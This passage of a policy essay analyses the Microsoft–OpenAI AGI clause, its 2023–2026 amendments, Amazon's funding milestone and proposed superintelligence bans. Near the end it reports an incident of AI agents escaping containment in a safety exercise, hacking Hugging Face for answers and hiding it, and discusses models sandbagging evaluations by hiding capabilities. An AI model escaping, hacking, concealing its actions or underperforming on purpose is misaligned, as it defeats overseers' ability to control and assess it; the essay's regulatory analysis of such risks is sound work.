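The judge would then have needed to see the contract. Musk's lawyers took the definition from OpenAI's website and referred to a licence from September 2020, which covered GPT-3. Microsoft's rights to GPT-4 came from later agreements. The companies reportedly added a profit test in 2023, but it became public only in December 2024, ten months after Musk sued. A judge who read only the website could have applied the wrong test, or applied the right one but misunderstood its effect under the contract.

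Expert evidence would also have been a problem, because US courts expect experts to use a reliable method, and in 2024 there was no established method for comparing an AI system with people across the economy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which compare AI systems with people on paid work, did not come out until late 2025. Each side's expert would have had to design a test for the case, and OpenAI would have controlled most of the information about how GPT-4 worked.

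Musk would also have carried the burden of proof, which in an ordinary civil case means showing that something is more likely than not. That standard is hard to apply to a definition with several parts. Suppose a judge thought it 70% likely that GPT-4 was autonomous enough and 60% likely that it outperformed people at most work. Each part is more likely than not, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Musk would win only if the judge applied the standard to each part separately.

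The judge would also have had to choose a date. Musk's lawyers asked whether GPT-4 "constitutes" AGI, in the present tense, but the licence presumably depended on whether it was AGI when Microsoft received it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept updating it. By the verdict in May 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times, and GPT-5.5 was winning or tying most comparisons with professionals on GDPval. A ruling that GPT-4 was not AGI would have left open whether GPT-5.5 was. Q* had also developed further. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and OpenAI released the first model from that work, o1, in September.

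The time limit that defeated Musk's lawsuit in 2026 would have been even harder to apply to a claim that AGI had been reached. The jury had to decide when he should have known about a corporate restructuring, which at least came with announcements and documents. If AI systems improve gradually, a court would struggle to decide when one became AGI, and so when the time to sue began to run.

### Whether courts are fit to decide

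The argument for using courts is that they regularly apply vague terms. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware judge had to decide whether a drug company had suffered a "material adverse effect", which would let the buyer walk away from a merger. The agreement gave no figure. The judge estimated that fixing the company's problems with regulators would cost about $900 million, or 21% of its value, and ruled that this was enough. A judge could similarly hear evidence about the share of paid work that a system does better than people and decide whether it amounts to "most". Courts can also order a company to hand over documents, question its engineers under oath and appoint an expert who works for neither side, which a private panel may be unable to do.

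Patent law is an even closer comparison, because lay jurors measure a technical achievement against human ability when they decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Gonzalez Rogers had patent disputes in mind when she told jurors that Musk's case was not a technical one. But patent law settles several questions that the definition of AGI leaves open.

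| Question | Obviousness in US patent law | AGI in the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with whom? | A person of ordinary skill in the field | "Humans" |
| On what date? | Generally the date of the patent application | Not specified |
| Who must prove it, and how firmly? | Whoever challenges the patent, by clear and convincing evidence | Not specified, so probably whoever relies on AGI, on the ordinary civil standard |
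| Who interprets the words? | The judge, usually before the jury hears the evidence | Not specified |

The comparison therefore only partly supports having a court decide whether AGI has been reached. Jurors can handle the patent question because Congress and judges have spent decades narrowing it. A court asked about AGI in 2024 would have had to do all of that narrowing in a single case, knowing which side each choice helped.

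Another argument against courts is that they are slow. More than two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and the court still did not reach the merits. A ruling on AGI would have come too late to control a system that OpenAI was about to release. Public hearings are a poor place to examine a secret model, especially when the claimant owns a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a court ordering the company to handle its technology differently would have to keep supervising it afterwards.

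These objections apply mainly to a judge who decides from scratch whether a system is AGI, and are much weaker if the judge only reviews somebody else's decision. Under the 2019 terms, the board had to decide, and courts often examine whether a party with that kind of discretion used it honestly. A judge could have read the minutes and asked whether the directors ever considered the question and whether they had listened to their own researchers, without having to compare GPT-4 with human workers. That would have tested Musk's allegation that the board was avoiding a finding.

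But the parties with the clearest right to bring such a claim had no reason to. Microsoft kept its licence as long as the board did not declare AGI, and OpenAI was not going to sue its own directors for failing to declare it.

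## What depended on a declaration, and how the stakes undid the clause

In 2019 Microsoft stood to lose at most a one-year licence to a single model from a declaration of AGI. By the end of 2025 a verified declaration would have stopped payments worth billions of dollars a year, although Microsoft would have kept OpenAI's models.

### The consequences under each version

The table shows how a declaration would have affected Microsoft's rights. "API exclusivity" means other companies could buy access to OpenAI's models for their own software only through Azure.

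| | 2019 contract | 2023 agreement, as reported | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to new models | Lost. The licence covered only "pre-AGI technologies". | Probably lost, if OpenAI's board found AGI | Kept through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Research methods | Not public | Probably lost along with the models | Lost on verification, or in 2030 if that came first |
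| Exclusive licence | Exclusive for only one year in any case | Lost on a finding of sufficient AGI | Lost at AGI |
| Cloud exclusivity | Azure was the exclusive cloud. Any link to AGI is not public. | API exclusivity apparently lasted until AGI | API exclusivity lasted until AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Not public | 20% through 2030. Any link to AGI is not public. | Lost on verification |
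| Microsoft building its own AGI | Not public | Not allowed before 2030. The effect of a declaration is not public. | Allowed. The compute thresholds ended on declaration. |

The 2023 column is the least certain, because it comes from press reports and from what the October 2025 announcement implies about earlier terms.

Most mistakes in the coverage concern the last column. Alex Heath, for example, wrote in Sources that the panel would declare AGI before "cutting off Microsoft". The panel would only have verified OpenAI's declaration, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 with or without a declaration. Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft's exclusive access lasted until both companies agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but Microsoft had no vote on that.

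The research rights were also narrower than they sound. In the October announcement, OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods used to develop its models, excluding model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. After verification, Microsoft could still have run and adapted OpenAI's finished products, but it would have lost the methods for training the next model and any model that OpenAI kept for internal use. If OpenAI had declared an unreleased research model to be AGI, Microsoft could have lost its rights to that model until OpenAI turned it into a product.

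The announcement also does not specify when the exclusive rights ended. They lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which could mean until OpenAI declared AGI or until the panel verified it. While the panel was at work, the companies could have disagreed over whether OpenAI was already free to sell its API through Amazon.

### What a year was worth

The revenue share is the easiest consequence to quantify. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that Microsoft had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. The companies have never published the percentage.

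OpenAI's latest reported annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI calculates this figure from its current subscription income plus a projection of a year's usage, so it is partly a forecast. It can also change quickly. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that OpenAI had indicated $70 billion for September before telling investors that the figure was $20 billion lower. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to Particle News, a news aggregator.

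If the October 2025 terms were still in force and the panel verified AGI a year earlier than it otherwise would have, OpenAI would keep the 20% of that year's revenue that it would have paid Microsoft. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 and presumably owns somewhat less now, because other investors have bought new shares, so the table assumes a quarter. If each dollar that OpenAI saves adds a dollar to its value, Microsoft gets back a quarter of what it gives up.

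| Revenue used | Revenue in the year | OpenAI saves | Microsoft loses, after its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue for 2025 | $13.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| OpenAI's first indication for September 2026 | $70 billion | $14 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Yearly average in the forecast behind the May 2026 report | $135 billion | $27 billion | $20.3 billion |

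The last row comes from a report in The Information that the revenue share could have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030. At 20%, that implies total revenue of $675 billion, or an average of $135 billion a year if the forecast covers the five years from 2026 to 2030.

At $10 billion a year, even a declaration that would probably fail might have been worth making. If OpenAI had thought there was a one in ten chance that the panel would agree, and that OpenAI would otherwise have to wait another year, the expected saving would have been $1 billion. A failed attempt would have cost far less, unless it made the panel more sceptical the next time.

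OpenAI might not have saved the full amount. Until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue. If those payments had stopped at the same time, OpenAI would have gained less. The October terms also spread OpenAI's payments over a longer period, so it would probably have kept paying for earlier years after verification.

The cost to Microsoft of losing access to new models, a risk under the 2023 terms, is harder to estimate. Microsoft's sales to OpenAI reached $24.1 billion in Microsoft's 2026 financial year, about 70% of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. That leaves about $10 billion from other customers. Some of them were buying products built on OpenAI's models, so a rough guess is that a few billion dollars a year was at risk, plus whatever growth Microsoft expected. Losing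 OpenAI as a customer would therefore probably have hurt Microsoft more than losing its models, but nothing published made OpenAI's purchases of Azure services depend on AGI.

### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI's revenue was much smaller in 2025, but its forecasts were already large, and the AGI clause became one of the main obstacles in the companies' negotiations. The documents establish only that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and what the two sides agreed in October. Almost all accounts of the negotiations in between come from unnamed sources.

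According to The Information, Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused. This account is easy to believe, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval by the end of the year and the power to declare AGI was the main thing it could offer to give up.

WIRED reported that OpenAI had prepared a paper sorting AI capabilities into five levels but had not published it. Its sources said the Microsoft negotiations were one reason, since a public scale could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI disputed that. The reported worry makes sense, since Microsoft could have judged any declaration against OpenAI's own scale. But companies hold back papers for many reasons, and the accounts of OpenAI's motive conflict.

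OpenAI reportedly considered declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent. Windows Central described the idea as releasing an agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer and using it to cut ties with Microsoft. This would have been a weak case under the charter's definition, because programming is only one occupation, and a system that beat every programmer would still be far from outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

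The agent would have had a better chance under the profit test. Suppose OpenAI forecast that companies would pay $20,000 a year for each of a million agents for ten years, and that half the revenue would be profit. The profit would total $100 billion. But Microsoft could have disputed that forecast, whereas it had no say over a finding under the charter's definition.

OpenAI probably did not come close to declaring AGI, since a declaration would have led to a lawsuit against Microsoft, whose consent it needed. The reports are better evidence that Microsoft had to take the possibility seriously, which Fortune also reported. The clause affected the negotiations without any declaration, because OpenAI could use it as a threat for as long as Microsoft believed the board might act on it.

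The October 2025 agreement fits this account. Microsoft got the outside panel, lasting rights to OpenAI's models and the freedom to build AGI itself, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, release the weights of some models, and serve US national security customers through any cloud. It also kept its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence. The clause remained, but OpenAI could no longer use it to threaten what had mattered most to Microsoft in 2023.

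### Amazon's condition

In February 2026 a second large contract seemed about to include an AGI condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information, described terms still under negotiation. Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing.

Amazon and OpenAI signed two days later, on 27 February. Amazon disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, that it had to invest the $35 billion once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or went public in the United States. Amazon could choose to invest earlier. The attached contract calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition. The documents therefore confirm the listing condition but not the AGI condition.

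That same day, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone was not AGI. That doesn't really settle the question, because Altman was talking about deals that end, and the reported milestone would have started a payment. The remark is better evidence of what he had come to think of the Microsoft clause.

The contract required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. Those deadlines suit an event with an obvious date, such as reaching a revenue target or launching a product. They would be very hard to apply to the charter's definition of AGI, unless the date came from something else, such as a ruling by the Microsoft panel. The drafters may also have called the milestone AGI but defined it by something countable.

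The condition no longer matters because Amazon has paid. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the timing of its payments.

Nothing about the payments suggests that OpenAI had reached an AGI milestone. A funding event required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the partial purchase in the second quarter was probably voluntary, though the contract also allowed Amazon to split the purchase if regulators had approved only some of the shares. The final purchase could have been voluntary too.

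### The April 2026 amendment

The Amazon deal tested Microsoft's exclusive rights. Amazon's cloud became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. Foley wrote that Microsoft made "some noises" about disputing the deal but did not sue. On the day of the signing, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their agreements had always allowed such collaborations. They added that Microsoft was still entitled to a share of the revenue from these partnerships, and that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed.

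Exactly two months later they replaced most of what depended on AGI. The amendment of 27 April kept OpenAI's payments at the same percentage through 2030, whatever its technology could do. It also let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and ended Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of the cap on its payments to Microsoft. In May, Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) gave the figure but noted that Reuters could not verify it.

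The $38 billion cap gives some indication of how OpenAI valued its chance of ending the payments early. Suppose its revenue is $40 billion in 2026 and $60 billion in 2027, so that it owes Microsoft $20 billion for the two years. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have paid nothing more if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027. Without verification, it would have paid a total of $135 billion through 2030, based on the forecast The Information reported. OpenAI would have expected to pay less than $38 billion under the old terms only if it put the chance of verification by the end of 2027 at 84% or more.

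| | Forecast reported by The Information | Revenue flat at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms, no verification by 2030 | $135 billion | $50 billion |
| Old terms, verification at the end of 2027 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| New terms | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Chance of verification at which the old terms cost the same | 84% | 40% |

Revenue has since been flat, which would make the bargain look worse for OpenAI. But in April its executives were presumably working from figures closer to those in the first column. They could therefore agree to the cap without believing that AGI was far away, as long as they doubted that a panel would confirm it within about two years. Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest such a finding.

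Microsoft's side is harder to explain, since on the same forecast it gave up $97 billion. It would get back about $24 billion of that as a shareholder if it owned a quarter of OpenAI. It also no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, or worry that a panel would stop OpenAI's payments. Microsoft may never have believed the forecast. On an earnings call two days later, reported in Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, Nadella put the technology first, describing "a frontier model, royalty-free" with rights through 2032.

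Foley, Willison and The Verge inferred from the amendment that the "until AGI" term had ended. This remains unconfirmed for the research rights and for the compute thresholds on models Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology.

Later filings have not settled the matter. A public prospectus for a US listing normally includes a company's most important contracts with sensitive parts removed, as Amazon's filing did. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a statement published around the same time, Altman listed giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among the company's goals. Meeting that goal would no longer change what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

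### Why the companies gave it up

The definition's vagueness does not fully explain why the clause failed. The two companies could not agree on what the definition meant, but it was already vague in 2019, when that bothered nobody, and by 2026 they had a procedure for dealing with the vagueness. The definition never produced a wrong answer, because nobody ever used it, but it did not let either company predict what a panel would decide.

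The growing stakes are probably the strongest explanation for why the clause became intolerable. By 2026, a single yes-or-no finding could have moved tens of billions of dollars. Companies usually accept contract terms of that size only when they can estimate the odds. Here the odds depended on how a panel with no track record would apply a phrase with several reasonable readings to a secret model.

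The stakes were already very large when the companies kept the clause in October 2025, so their size doesn't explain the timing of the amendment. OpenAI's plan to go public probably explains more of it. In March 2026 the company warned prospective investors that it could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. A spokesperson called this a standard legal warning, unconnected to any prospectus. The companies amended the agreement in April, and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public six weeks later.

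PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that without the $38 billion cap on its payments to Microsoft, OpenAI could not generate enough cash to cover its spending before its infrastructure bills peak. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028. This is a good reason for OpenAI to want a cap, but a weaker reason to drop the AGI condition, which could only have reduced what OpenAI paid. However, a buyer of shares would have had to guess when a panel might rule, and Microsoft was unlikely to accept a cap while the panel could still stop the payments before OpenAI reached it. The companies' explanation, which mentions "certainty" and "greater predictability", is consistent with this, though announcements of amended contracts often use such words.

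Heath's simpler answer was that OpenAI valued access to other companies' computing power more than anything it could get from Microsoft by reaching AGI. This explains the end of exclusivity very well, because the October terms would have made OpenAI wait for AGI before selling its API through Amazon, while the April terms let it do so immediately. The analysts Foley interviewed gave other reasons for ending exclusivity, including that neither company still had a clear lead and that regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. None of these explanations would by itself have required the companies to change the revenue share.

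Most plausibly, the growing stakes made both companies want to drop the clause, and the Amazon deal and the planned listing gave them the occasion to do so. The evidence for the role of the deal and the listing is mostly timing, and no document or named executive has confirmed it.

Whatever their reasons, the companies needed only each other's agreement to change the AGI terms. They did so in 2023, in October 2025 and in April 2026, each time after the money at stake had grown. Contracts ordinarily work this way. Amazon's commitment letter, whose text is public, lets its two signatories change any term in writing. The people OpenAI's mission was supposed to benefit had not signed the contract with Microsoft, and neither company had to ask them before changing it.

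## Applying the lessons to a law that forbids superintelligence

Lawmakers could copy very little of the AGI clause into a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would reverse the incentives that the clause relied on. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the contract could safely leave the declaration to OpenAI. A developer under a ban would have strong reason to deny that its system was superintelligent, because it would lose the system and perhaps face prosecution if anyone established that it was. Altman's claim to have built AGI did OpenAI no harm, but under a ban prosecutors could quote such a claim as evidence.

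Microsoft also had the motive and much of the knowledge to challenge a false declaration of AGI, because it hosted OpenAI's models, had rights to its technology and would have lost money from such a declaration. Under a ban, a developer's false denial that its model was superintelligent would harm the public, who cannot inspect the model. A regulator would have to challenge the denial, using whatever access the law gave it.

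An AGI declaration would also have come only after OpenAI had built the system. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban fear, a law against it has to apply before the system exists. Only two of the contract terms that became public applied that early: the reported bar on Microsoft building its own AGI before 2030, and the compute thresholds that replaced it. The companies dropped the bar in 2025, and nobody outside them knows whether the thresholds ever held back a training run.

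Finally, the two companies had agreed to the clause. They could accept a vague definition because each thought the risk was tolerable, and they could replace it when they no longer did. A law binds developers who never agreed to it, including companies that do not exist yet. Developers would still lobby to change the law, but they would need a majority of a legislature to do it.

### How the proposed texts define superintelligence

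Nobody has yet passed a ban, but there are several proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. In October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal whose signers included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another nonprofit, published a draft international agreement for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

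Two bills followed in September 2026. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Limit that applies earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI that has, or could easily gain, all of three traits: long autonomous operation, performance that matches or exceeds people's "across most domains or tasks", and a possible capacity to change itself in ways that could escape control | Testing duties above 10²⁶ training operations |
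| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | None |
| MIRI's draft agreement | AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" | Monitoring and restriction of precursors |
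| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that has, or could easily gain, abilities that match or exceed people's "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Pause above 10²⁵ operations, and limits on "precursor characteristics" |

These definitions require very different levels of ability. A system that equals people in many fields and surpasses them in none could be superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill, but would fall far short of it under the Statement. The wording in the table comes from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Press reports made the bill's threshold sound higher. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence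 ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote that it beats people in most domains.

A case could depend on whether the law covers systems that match professionals or only those that exceed them. GPT-5.5 won or tied most of its GDPval comparisons with professionals. A prosecutor could argue that it already meets "match or exceed" across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would ban a product OpenAI had been selling for months. The sponsors probably did not intend that, since they proposed a separate, temporary pause for today's most advanced systems.

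The word "superintelligence" would not help a court much either. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

It also matters whether a definition joins its parts with "and" or "or". Hawley and Blumenthal require all three traits, so a regulator who was 80% sure of each would be only about 51% sure that a system had all three, if the traits were independent. Sanders and Casar require only one of two, so under the same assumption a regulator who was 30% sure of each would also be 51% sure that at least one applied. Their ban is therefore much easier to trigger, as they presumably wanted.

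MIRI's draft, Sobel's bill and one half of the Sanders–Casar definition describe what a system could do to people or governments. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* takes a similar approach to a separate British proposal, defining superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". These definitions avoid the argument about which humans and which work to compare a system with. But like the profit test, they depend on a forecast, because a regulator could not safely observe a system disempowering humanity.

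The Hawley–Blumenthal bill deals with this in the most practical way, by basing developers' duties on a compute threshold instead of its definition of superintelligence. At 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asks for them. The department would use the definition only to decide what to look for when it advises Congress. The programme would last seven years, and the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the institute's technical governance site, supports the bill as an institutional foundation, with a few small reservations.

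MIRI's own draft goes further in the same direction. Its definition of superintelligence explains the agreement's purpose, but the actual prohibition is a limit of 10²⁴ operations on training runs, which is less computation than it took to train many models already on sale. MIRI accepts that this would stop a great many harmless systems, because it considers missing a dangerous one far worse.

None of these texts is close to becoming law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not support Sobel's bill but was considering narrower national security measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely pass. According to Cappelletti, the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it.

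### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026, seven months after the amendment that made OpenAI's payments independent of any finding about AGI, Altman and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold.

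OpenAI does not define the limits it wants. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company did not propose a first threshold, anyone to check compliance, or any consequence for breaking the rules. It did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how capable the models are, because people can struggle to follow the reasoning of a fairly weak system. In the comment *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes the present text, which would not stop anyone from training anything, though OpenAI presented it as a starting point.

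The proposal is more specific about measurement. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for a shared measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The product is 1/128, and its fourth root is about 0.297. The perplexity is 1 divided by that root, or about 3.4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words each time, so a lower perplexity is better.

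In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other training methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and he published OpenAI's own perplexity scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a commentator from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thought it much better than compute for this purpose because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Perplexity would reflect those gains, which a compute threshold would miss.

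A model's error in predicting text would still be a proxy, and it could diverge from the abilities the law is meant to limit. The score depends on which text the evaluators choose, and a developer can lower it by training on similar text. It also describes a model before the later training that teaches it to use tools and finish long tasks, so two models with the same score could differ a great deal at work. Nor does the score give a useful comparison between AI and people. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English in 1951 by having them guess the next letter, but skill at guessing letters has little to do with skill at accounting or chemistry. A limit defined "relative to people" would still require testing people on that kind of work.

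### The European Union's procedure

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a working procedure. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the Act compares models with other models, regulators do not have to decide what people can do, but the category cannot mark a fixed level of danger.

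The procedure has several parts:

1. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, or of learning that it will.
2. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, and the model then stays in the category.
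3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers criteria such as the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it.
4. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model belongs in the category or poses a concrete risk. The panel gives its reasons, but the Commission decides.
5. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

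The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

This procedure has mostly been routine so far. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, so the presumption covers many systems without anyone having to judge them. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, and four months is too short for a company to have challenged one and received a judgment. The rebuttal, the designation and the expert alert have not yet led to a well-known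 dispute.

Lawmakers can therefore learn more from the structure than from the results. The Commission can start a case without waiting for the developer, and the developer has to rebut a presumption, so the regulator does not have to prove everything. But a company whose model is wrongly classified only has to run extra tests and write reports. Under a ban it would lose the model, so it would fight the classification much harder.

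### One model under a draft law: the definition and the early warning

Suppose a legislature combined parts of these texts. Its law forbids anyone to develop an AI system that far exceeds human experts across most cognitive work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If training uses more than 10²⁷ operations in total, the developer is presumed to need permission. An agency enforces the law with advice from a panel of independent experts. A company called Alder is planning its next model.

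Alder's lawyers would begin with the definition. The contract's history suggests that lawmakers should settle in advance the questions that Microsoft and OpenAI left open: which people a system is compared with, which work counts, what share of that work it must cover, and on what date. They could attach a schedule to the law that lists, for example, 40 fields. A system might count as far ahead in a field if it beats 90% of practising experts, with ties not counting, and the line could be 30 of the 40 fields. If Alder's current model is far ahead in 24, the company knows roughly how close it is to the line before it trains another.

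The contracts cannot show whether a schedule like this would work, because the companies never published one and may never have written one. The contracts also set the line at about human level, where professionals can judge the work. Experts may not be able to rank two answers that are both better than anything they could produce. In some fields they can check results instead, by running a program or using a proof checker. In others, such as managing a company or advising a government, results take years to appear. Lawmakers might have to leave such fields off the list, even though they matter a great deal for power over people.

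The early-warning threshold should catch Alder before it finishes its model. Alder estimates that its main training run will take 9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the threshold. It then plans another 3 × 10²⁶ for later training in which the model practises long tasks, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁷. Alder therefore needs permission only if the law counts all training. The thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 were ambiguous in a similar way. A law should count the total, as the EU's does. The contracts are not evidence of whether a compute threshold can stop a company that wants to exceed it, since Microsoft is not known to have reached one.

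Sanders and Casar add a second kind of early warning, "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to watch for. This difference matters because some of these traits have already appeared. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their task, and tried to hide what they were doing. A ban triggered by deception alone would therefore cover systems that exist now, but deception is a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

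### Opening a case and getting access to the model

Suppose Alder counts only the main run and tells nobody. Under every public version of the Microsoft–OpenAI terms, the process would not have started, because only OpenAI could start it. The draft law would have to let the agency open a case on its own initiative and require it to respond to an alert from the expert panel within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days.

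The first report of a breach might well come from an Alder employee. Cappelletti names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill, so some employees would presumably go to a regulator if the law protected them. Another likely source is the company that rents Alder its chips, the nearest equivalent to Microsoft, because it knows how much computing power Alder uses. But it also earns money from every hour of training, so a law could require it to report large runs.

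Rivals would have plenty of reason to report Alder, and their reports would sometimes be correct. When Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI warned that he would use the case to get access to its records and technology. The draft law could allow rivals to submit evidence without letting them see the file.

The agency then needs the model itself. The companies published nothing about what access their expert panel would have had, so the contracts offer little help here. The list of materials in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a better starting point. The bill's penalty for refusing to provide them is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 0.7% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported in November 2026. A developer close to building a very valuable system might pay the minimum penalty rather than hand them over.

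Access to the weights is still not enough, because Alder wants a low score. It could hand over a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on the kinds of tasks the agency uses. The model might also do badly on purpose without anyone at Alder intending it. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of "scheming behavior" includes an AI system hiding its true capabilities. OpenAI would have wanted to look more capable to an AGI panel, which is why the contract's history contains no example of a company trying to look less capable.

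Evaluators can respond by training the model themselves to bring out what it can do. The same method could give a meaning to "easily modified". The law might define an easy modification as one that takes no more than 1% of the original training compute. For Alder's model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins, so the agency would need an explicit exemption to run its own test.

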